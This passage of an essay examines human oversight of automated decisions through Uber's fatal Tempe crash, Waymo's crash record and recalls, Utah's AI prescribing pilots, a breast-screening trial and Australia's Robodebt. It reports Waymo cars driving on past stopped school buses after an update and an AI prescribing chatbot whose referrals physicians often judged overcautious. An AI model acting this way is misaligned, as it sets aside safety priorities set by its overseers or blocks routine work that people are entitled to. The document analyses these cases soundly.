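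The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before the car hit her. Avoiding it would have taken harder braking than the designers' limit of 0.71 times the acceleration of gravity. The designers worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason, so they had the software wait one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It did not alert the driver during that second. When the second ended, the car still could not avoid the crash within its braking limit, and the designers had ruled out braking hard just to soften an impact. With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alarm and prepared to slow down gradually.

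The Volvo had its own automatic emergency brake, but Uber's system switched it off in self-driving mode, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulations, the brake avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's walk and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, which favors the brake, but a British track test with a dummy also showed that the brake would have prevented the collision or greatly slowed the car.

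That left the driver, who had been streaming a television show on her phone for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down again six seconds before the impact, looked up with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

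### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this kind of job in her article "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which was mostly about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks they do not know how to automate, usually including taking over when the automation fails. People who seldom control a process lose the skill, yet they have to step in when something unusual has happened. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people.

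She also pointed out that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch something for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Her evidence came from Norman Mackworth, who in the 1940s asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour. The NTSB cites later research, in settings from simulated industrial plants to air traffic control, and concludes that people are worse at detecting failures in machines that seldom fail.

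The driver in Tempe had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. Earlier on the trip when the car hit Herzberg, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road, and nothing happened. In an ordinary car, a driver who did that would soon learn not to do it again.

Unlike Mackworth's subjects, who were trying to pay attention, Uber's driver chose to put on a television show. The NTSB still calls her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning that people pay less attention to a system because it has worked so far. One driver's behaviour cannot show how much of the distraction was due to complacency and how much to irresponsibility. Uber should have planned for both, since it had made her attention its main safeguard.

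Uber instead made lapses more likely and harder to catch. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, after installing a tablet that made it easier to log events. A second person could have spotted hazards, and a driver would have been embarrassed to watch television in front of them. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the video. Uber gave the driver in the crash an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. After the crash, it put a second person back in the car and began to monitor drivers' attention in real time.

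### Who took the blame

In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The NTSB does not assign blame, but it named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against their complacency; Arizona's lax supervision of testing; and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

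The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the driver's position a "moral crumple zone", a term from her 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

The Tempe driver only partly fits this description. She could have braked at any moment, and the streetlights gave enough light for her to see Herzberg. But she had no say in the one-second delay, the missing alert, the disabled emergency brake or the removal of her colleague, and those decisions would have left any other distracted driver in the same position. It may have been fair to convict her, but because she was the only one charged, no criminal court examined whether the people who made those decisions had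 also been negligent.

### Waymo's crash record

An ordinary Waymo taxi has no employee behind the wheel who could lose concentration or be blamed for a crash. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its number of crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

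| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Injury, with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
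| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, perhaps because a car can do little about a driver who runs into the back of it.

Waymo's researchers calculated the human baseline by dividing police-reported crashes by the miles that people drove in the same counties. They left out freeways and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human figure for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of these go unreported to the police. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier version of the analysis, published in a peer-reviewed journal.

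Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but the data are public, and others have made their own comparisons. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, estimated which of Waymo's crashes would normally have led to a police report. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* puts Waymo's rate of such crashes 68% below that of human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles. The reduction is smaller than in Waymo's own table, but this measure also includes crashes in which nobody was hurt.

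The average human driver is a low standard in one respect, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. Waymo has not shown by this method that its cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver, because nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Part of the advantage might also come from Waymo's newer cars, though a study with the insurer Swiss Re compared them with recent models over 25 million miles and still found 90% fewer injury claims. The comparisons with human drivers do not cover driving in snow, and Waymo says it has driven too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths alone.

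### School buses, floods and roadworks

A good average safety record can hide a fault that appears only in one kind of situation. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for these buses. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator. The cars' software was designed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After an update changed how it predicted other vehicles' movements, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was obstructing the bus and moved the car on, in effect prioritizing getting out of the way over waiting for children.

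Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions. It had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025 and issued a formal recall in December. Texas authorities had asked it to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), but it refused. The update may not have been enough. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new investigation into 2,895 cars on 9 November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix. Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

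Two more recalls in 2026 concerned hazards that most people would recognise at once. NHTSA warned that the cars might slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. In another notice, it warned that they could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep driving at speed. Waymo responded by limiting where and in what weather its cars drove while it worked on the software. The crash comparison leaves out freeways, so it could not have captured the construction fault.

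### When the car asks a person

When a Waymo car's software cannot interpret a scene, it can send a question to a remote assistance agent, who answers or suggests a course but does not drive. This form of deferral puts a human in the loop for one question at a time. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any moment for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

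The agents can be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo car that correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent an agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

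*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters to seven self-driving companies, rightly uses this incident to question the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The report also criticises Waymo because half of its agents work overseas and need no US driving licence. Whether or not that complaint is fair, it does not explain the mistake in Austin, because the agent was in Michigan.

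A different weakness appeared on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a human agent. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many requested confirmation at once that the agents fell behind. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that more than 1,500 cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, and that people had to go out and retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. The stalled cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

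A power cut can quickly overwhelm such a system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,500 cars each ask one question an hour and each answer takes a minute. On average, 25 agents are busy. If a power cut makes every car ask once every five minutes, the company needs 300. Staffing for the average works only while cars run into difficulties independently, and a power cut gives them all the same difficulty at once. The cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, notes that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car separately.

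Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the episode was an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right, since it is sensible for one confused car to stop and ask. Waymo improved its emergency procedures, but it also gave the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed "more decisively". The company therefore reduced the strain on its human backup partly by letting the cars decide more often.

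### Moor's imagined case

In the case Moor imagines against the override, driverless cars make roads much safer, and accidents soar when people take over. Waymo's record supports the first part for injuries, but not yet for deaths. It doesn't test the second, because it compares Waymo's cars with people who drive the whole way, not with people who take over from the software. In Tempe, the harm came from a failure to override the software, and an attentive driver would probably have saved Herzberg. The crash is a reason not to rely on an override from someone who has had almost nothing to do for weeks, but it isn't evidence that overriding makes driving deadlier.

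The wrong answer in Austin is closer to what Moor had in mind, since it would presumably have been better for the car to wait. But one mistake is little evidence of whether the agents do more harm than good overall. Researchers would need to compare outcomes in similar situations with and without an agent's help. They cannot start because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office even how often their agents step in.

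People also still override Waymo's cars from a distance, as when the company restricted freeway driving. Engineers making that kind of decision can study incident reports and think for days, while the Tempe driver had only seconds. So even if Moor's case for removing the override from the car is right, it would not justify removing people's power to take the cars off a road.

We can learn even less from crash rates about the dilemmas philosophers discuss, in which a car must hit one person or another. Such cases are too rare to noticeably affect the totals, and we couldn't tell from a count of crashes which choice was right anyway. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out choosing between potential victims by personal features such as age or sex. It also held that true dilemmas depend too much on the situation for anyone to settle them in advance.

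More ordinary moral choices are already in the software. Uber's designers weighed the risk of needless braking against the risk to someone in the road, and Waymo's had to decide whether keeping out of the way or waiting for children took priority. A low crash rate does not show that they chose well, because it leaves out harm that involves no collision, such as the delay when a stalled Waymo car holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

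## Medicine: extending a machine's authority in stages

An automated external defibrillator, the kind kept on the wall of a station or gym, lets a bystander help someone who has collapsed. The bystander sticks two pads to the person's chest, and the device reads the heart's electrical rhythm and decides whether a shock would help. It checks mainly for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. On most models the bystander must press a button to give a recommended shock, and the button does nothing if the device finds no rhythm that a shock could correct. Fully automatic models give the shock themselves after a warning.

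In 2017 Zijlstra and colleagues published a study of 1,114 recordings from defibrillators used in real emergencies in the Netherlands. The devices recognised 99% of coarse ventricular fibrillation, the kind with large, distinct waves, and 98% of the rhythms that did not require a shock.

The defibrillator does not need to understand death, because everyone involved already agrees that the patient should be saved if possible. A cardiologist can check each of its decisions afterwards against the recorded heart rhythm. Waiting for an expert would also be worse than most mistakes, since without CPR the chance of survival falls by roughly 7–10% with each minute before the shock. And a person has already made the judgment that takes some understanding, by recognizing that the patient is unresponsive and not breathing normally.

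Implanted defibrillators act without a human operator, so a lot depends on their settings. In 2012, MADIT-RIT, a trial of 1,500 patients, compared devices set to intervene at a heart rate of 170 beats a minute with devices set to intervene at 200. The second group had about 80% fewer needless interventions and about half as many deaths. By counting deaths, the trial showed that the lower setting, which had seemed more cautious, was less safe.

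### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is giving machines authority over prescriptions in steps. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to set aside a state rule for one company for up to 12 months at a time, so that officials can observe the results. In October 2026, Nolla Health began using an AI system to issue initial prescriptions for acne under such an agreement. Adults in Utah fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and 10 to 15 minutes later they receive a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

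The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it must block or pass on anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out the three stages:

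| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it. |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every prescription afterwards, at least weekly. |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a handover to a person. |

To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. After a severe adverse event, automatic prescribing pauses and physicians again review every case.

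From the second stage on, no physician has to see a prescription before the patient does, which leaves human review to the weekly check. That would be reckless for a heart drug, but acne creams act over weeks and most of the harm they do is reversible, so a physician who finds a mistake a few days later can usually still correct it. The Office likewise demands more evidence for any proposal where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. The safeguards still have gaps; for example, a questionnaire cannot screen out a pregnant patient who does not know she is pregnant.

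Each prescription is issued under a physician's licence, but from the second stage on, that physician may never have looked at it. The physician could then become a moral crumple zone, like the driver in Tempe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) leaves some of the liability with Nolla, because it forbids the company to disclaim responsibility for harm in its terms of service. A state cannot waive federal law, however, and in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the law professor Sara Gerke asks whether the system is a medical device that needed review by the US Food and Drug Administration before the pilot began.

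### What the renewal pilot found

Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases, but that figure comes from the company. There is a fuller record of an older pilot, in which a chatbot from the company Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs since January 2026. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about medical history and checks a national pharmacy database. It then either recommends a renewal or transfers the patient to a Doctronic doctor. In the first phase, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy.

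TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the chatbot recommended renewal for about 72% of requests and passed the rest to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the other 9%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, and that 97% of the recommended renewals were approved by at least one physician.

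The 97% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the second physician saw only cases that the first had not approved, so a second opinion could raise the figure but not lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has since begun an independent review. In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides, officials told the state's medical board that clinicians agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. That is a sensible comparison, but it doesn't rule out mistakes that the system and the clinicians share.

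Such mistakes are quite possible here, because the reviewers judged each case on the information the chatbot had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what the pharmacy database leaves out, including blood tests, new diagnoses and hospital discharge notes. If a hospital stopped a patient's drug last month and the patient does not mention it, the chatbot may find a valid prescription and recommend renewal. A physician working from the same information may well agree.

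The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot, in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed. The board had learned of the agreement only after the chatbot went live. Its members argued that every refill is a clinical decision, because the dose may need adjusting and a patient who keeps renewing a prescription without being assessed may stay on an outdated drug for years.

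State officials refused the next day, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every renewal. This does not answer the objection to later phases, in which physicians would review renewals only afterward, and eventually only a sample of them. The American College of Physicians (2026) took up that objection in June and opposed any move to automatic renewals without independent evidence that they are safe. It argued that the system's agreement with physicians is not enough evidence by itself, and that researchers should also look for significant problems the system misses.

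The state made a better argument in its memorandum, which compares the chatbot with how doctors actually handle refills. A covering clinician often works through a queue of requests with little individual review, and in most states a pharmacist who can't reach the prescriber may give an emergency refill based on the dispensing history alone. Missed medication also harms patients, and published estimates link it to about 125,000 US deaths a year. But the state concedes in the same memorandum that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which is what the chatbot handles.

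In response to the criticism, the state removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and proposed extra checks for blood thinners. It also told Doctronic to delete the claim that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" from its terms of service.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page from about three months in, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, records no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet.

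### What a clean record proves

Suppose that Nolla's first 100 patients all do well. The true failure rate need not be zero, because a fairly safe system can get through 100 cases by luck. If the true rate is *f* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

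(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *f* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3%, and after 500 it is 0.6%. Nolla would need 30,000 cases without a failure to bring the bound down to one in 10,000.

A failure rate of 3% might be tolerable if a failure means a week of irritated skin, but not if it means harm to an unborn child. The 95% agreement target is even looser, because a system that disagrees with the physicians in five of its first 100 cases could have a true disagreement rate of about 10%.

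Utah's officials have already corrected one mistake of this kind. Doctronic could originally leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of little more than one for each drug on its list. A good record with a common blood pressure pill is very little evidence of how the system will handle a blood thinner. The threshold is now 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs. If a group had no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 1.2%.

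The 3/*n* rule also assumes that later patients resemble the earlier ones. The first people to sign up for an acne app may be younger, healthier or better at describing their symptoms than later patients, and the state concedes in its memorandum that nobody knows how Doctronic's users select themselves. Even if the groups don't differ, a condition found in one patient in 100 has a 37% chance of not appearing among the first 100. According to Deseret News (2026), Doctronic advertised before the pilot that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. In the pilot, the first reviewer approved 91% of its renewals. The tasks and patients were different, so a record from one could not be applied to the other.

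The system can also change. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar quoted by TechTarget, warns that once a tool has been accepted, its maker may alter it substantially without the same scrutiny. Strictly speaking, a system's performance record starts over with each significant update. Waymo's trouble with school buses began with an update, after millions of miles of good driving.

Checking a sample of prescriptions is a weak way to catch mistakes that the early stages missed. If Nolla's system reached the third stage, issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and made a certain serious mistake once in every 1,000, physicians who checked a tenth of the prescriptions would find that mistake about once every ten months in a 12-month pilot. Finding it sooner would depend on patients reporting side effects, and some mistakes, such as missing a more serious skin disease, cause none.

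### When to pass a case to the doctor

A machine does not have to be good at every case if it can defer on the hard ones, and a simple formula shows when deferral is worthwhile. Let *p* be the machine's chance of error in a particular case, *h* the doctor's chance of error, *c* the cost of an error and *r* the cost of the doctor's review. Leaving the case with the machine costs *p* × *c* on average, and sending it to the doctor costs *h* × *c* + *r*. The case should therefore go to the doctor when

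*p* × *c* > *h* × *c* + *r*

Suppose an error costs $10,000, the doctor errs 2% of the time and a review costs $50. Sending a case to the doctor then costs $250 on average, $200 for errors and $50 for the review, so the machine should refer any case in which its own chance of error is above 2.5%. At 2.2%, the doctor would still be slightly more accurate, but the $50 review would save only $20 in errors on average.

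The formula depends on the machine's estimate of its own error. If a system estimates its chance of error at 1% for some unusual group of patients, and the true figure is 10%, it will keep those cases at an average cost of $1,000 each, instead of the $250 it would cost to send them to the doctor. The estimate is most likely to be wrong for patients unlike those the system was trained on, who are also the ones it most needs to pass on. The opposite mistake, sending the doctor a case in which the machine's chance of error really is 1%, wastes only $150.

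By that standard, Doctronic's chatbot makes the better kind of error. Physicians judged 31% of its referrals to them overcautious, or about 87 of every 1,000 requests. The state welcomed this caution and was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The danger is that needless reviews show up in the data immediately, while the harm from a renewal that a doctor should have stopped may take months to appear, or may never be traced to the renewal.

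People also disagree about *c*. A company that counts only what it might pay in compensation could value an error at $1,000, which raises the threshold from 2.5% to 7%. A patient who would lose a kidney might value it at $100,000, which lowers the threshold from 2.5% to 2.05%. Whoever writes the software has to choose a number, as with the harm to a refused loan applicant.

### Breast screening: a trial with a control group

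Sweden has tested a kind of deferral far more rigorously than Utah has. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish screening. In the MASAI trial, Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues randomly assigned almost 106,000 women either to this standard reading or to a system in which an AI program first scored the risk in each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

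| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings. But finding more cancers helps women only if it prevents harm later, and some of the extra cancers might never have caused any. The more important result is the number of interval cancers, which the researchers reported in 2026. Interval cancers are those found after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, so counting them shows what screening missed without relying on a radiologist's opinion.

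The researchers decided in advance to accept the new system only if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. They estimated a 12% fall, with a plausible range from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. So they showed that AI-supported screening was not much worse, and probably no worse at all, but they did not show that it prevents interval cancers.

The trial supports replacing the second reader for most women, but not the first, because at least one radiologist still looked at every mammogram. It also tested only one program in one country. But unlike the Utah pilots, it had a randomly chosen comparison group and measured an outcome that did not depend on whether the doctors and the program agreed. Bad advice of the kind that misled the 27 radiologists was apparently rare enough in MASAI that the program did more good than harm.

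### What happens to the doctor's skill

The deferral formula treats *h*, the doctor's chance of error, as fixed. A Polish study from 2025 gives some reason to doubt that. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

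Before the doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. After they began using it, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. This fall of six percentage points matters because patients whose doctors find fewer adenomas later develop more bowel cancer. The researchers suggested that doctors who get used to the AI's highlighting become less attentive without it.

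The study did not randomly assign doctors to regular AI use, so other explanations are possible. Venet Osmani, of Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after AI was introduced, from 795 to 1,382 when those done with AI are included, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. He also doubted that such experienced doctors would lose their skill within three months. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before its introduction. If the AI helps at all, something besides lost skill probably changed, perhaps the workload or the patients.

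The study is a reason to worry that doctors lose skill when they use AI, but it is not a reliable measure of how much they lose. The mechanism is plausible, though, and fits what Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants. Under the deferral formula, the loss of skill would also reinforce itself. If the doctor's error rate rises from 2% to 3%, the threshold in the example rises from 2.5% to 3.5%, and the machine keeps more cases. The doctor then gets less practice and sees harder cases. Hospitals could guard against this by having doctors do some examinations without AI and tracking their results. Some patients would then miss the benefit of the AI, which is hard to explain to them.

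### Whether the treatment is worth it

Some of the extra cancers found in MASAI were at the earliest stage, still confined to the milk ducts. The AI group had 68 of these and the other group 45. Some would have become dangerous without treatment and some would not, and nobody can yet reliably tell a woman which kind she has. She has to weigh surgery, and perhaps radiotherapy, against the risk that the cancer will become dangerous. A program might estimate that risk better than her doctor can, but it could not judge for her how much she minds the operation or the waiting.

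The same applies to renewals that look routine. The American College of Physicians includes changed treatment goals among the things a refill may need to take into account. An 88-year-old woman may take a blood pressure drug that lowers her risk of a stroke but makes her dizzy when she stands up. A rule-based check would renew the drug because it works and doesn't interact with her others. She might prefer a higher risk of a stroke to being afraid of her own stairs. A chatbot could and should ask her about this, so that she can decide.

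This question eventually arises even with the defibrillator. An implanted one cannot detect that its owner is dying of cancer and no longer wants to be rescued, so it will keep giving painful shocks to a failing heart. In 2004 Nathan Goldstein and colleagues published interviews with relatives of 100 patients who had died with these devices. Eight patients had received shocks in the last minutes of their lives. A clinician can turn the shocks off without surgery, but only 27 of the families remembered anyone mentioning that option.

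## Robodebt: an automated welfare calculation that hid a moral judgment

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system to find people who seemed to have received too much in benefits and to demand the money back. Australians came to call it Robodebt. According to the summary of the Federal Court of Australia's decision in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It admitted during the case that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated this way.

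Robodebt's software did little more than divide, subtract and send letters, though the name suggests that a robot made the decisions. Its arithmetic was right, apart from some faults that sometimes counted the same earnings twice.

### How averaging creates a debt

Australian law sets most working-age benefits by a person's actual income in each fortnight, so that people get help when they have little coming in. Recipients declared their earnings every fortnight, but employers reported to the tax office only a total for a longer period, often the whole financial year. Robodebt spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the person had declared. If the averaged income was high enough to reduce the benefit, and the person had not explained the difference, the system recorded an overpayment.

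Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses her job and receives a benefit for the other 13, correctly declaring no income. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. She appears to have hidden $1,000 of income in every fortnight she was on the benefit.

The size of the debt depends on the benefit rules. To keep the sum simple, suppose the benefit is $550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. Someone earning $1,000 would have received $125, so the system concludes that she received $425 too much each time:

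13 × $425 = $5,525

The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the demand to $6,077.50. She owes nothing.

More generally, suppose someone earns *Y* over the year and receives a benefit for *k* of the 26 fortnights, during which she really earns *E*. Averaging overstates her income while on the benefit by

*k* × *Y*/26 − *E*

This is zero only if she earned at the same rate on the benefit as over the whole year. But people usually claim a benefit because their earnings have fallen, so the errors mostly go against the recipient. Peter Whiteford, who studied the scheme's data for the later inquiry, writes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students are especially exposed to these errors because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. He told ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt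 debts* that when he first warned about averaging in 2017, he thought "they can't possibly have done that".

### The work that officers used to do

Tax records were already matched with benefit records before Robodebt, and a mismatch was a reason to open a file. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, described this older process in the overview of its report, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. Each year, compliance officers at the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, reviewed about 20,000 of the files most likely to involve large overpayments. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to give more specific payment information. Officers averaged a person's income only in limited circumstances, and often after the person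 had agreed that the result matched what they earned.

Under Robodebt, recipients got a letter and had to explain the mismatch online. That could mean finding payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Some employers had closed. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people towards the website. Many who logged on confirmed the employer's total because it was correct, but nobody warned them that the system would then average it.

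The system also averaged the income of people who did not answer. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Some of the others had presumably moved, since the department was writing to old addresses about old payments. The department could therefore expect the system to average the income of most people it wrote to. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online process.

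After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week. Its officers had once reviewed that many files in a year.

### Why the warnings failed

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had doubts about averaging before the scheme began. Others raised the same doubts for five years.

| When | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
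| Late 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law. | The proposal that reaches Cabinet in March 2015 does not mention averaging and says no new legislation is needed. |
| December 2016 | The national body for welfare organisations writes to the minister, and the press fills with stories of wrong debts. | Ministers defend the scheme and maintain that the system has not changed. |
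| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, asks whether averaging is lawful. | Officials give a false explanation, and the Ombudsman reports in April that the debts are accurate on the available information. |
| During the scheme | Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancel debts because averaging alone does not prove them. | Human Services recalculates those debts, does not appeal, and carries on averaging. |
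| August 2018 | Outside solicitors draft advice that averaging is not permissible. | Nobody has the draft finalised or acts on it. |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reaches the same conclusion. | In November the government stops raising debts on averaging alone. |

The Ombudsman's inquiry was the best chance to stop the scheme early. Officials first handed over only new in-house advice, which supported averaging "as a last resort" but cited no law. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, they produced the 2014 opinion and said the department had since changed the process to let people correct the figures, although the proposal had always included that option. Ministers then used the Ombudsman's report to answer everyone else, including a Senate committee, so the inquiry's failure weakened the other checks on the scheme.

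When people challenged their debts, the Department of Human Services kept correcting errors for those best able to complain, without treating the errors as evidence against its method. To appeal, a person had to understand a debt notice that gave no explanation of the sum. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other people could not learn from successful appeals. When a recipient, Madeleine Masterton, went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt to nil, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging.

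Officials also had a strong reason not to examine the scheme closely. The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt itself. The Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* quotes the Royal Commission's estimate that the scheme instead lost $565 million overall and cost $971 million to run and wind up.

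In 2021, 680 people sent the Federal Court of Australia objections to a proposed Robodebt settlement, and many described hardship, anxiety and shame at being treated as welfare cheats. One mother told the court that her son had killed himself after receiving a demand for a debt that she said he did not owe. Because these people chose to write in, we cannot tell from their accounts how common such harm was. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) referred to many documented deaths connected with a Robodebt.

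### Where the fault lay

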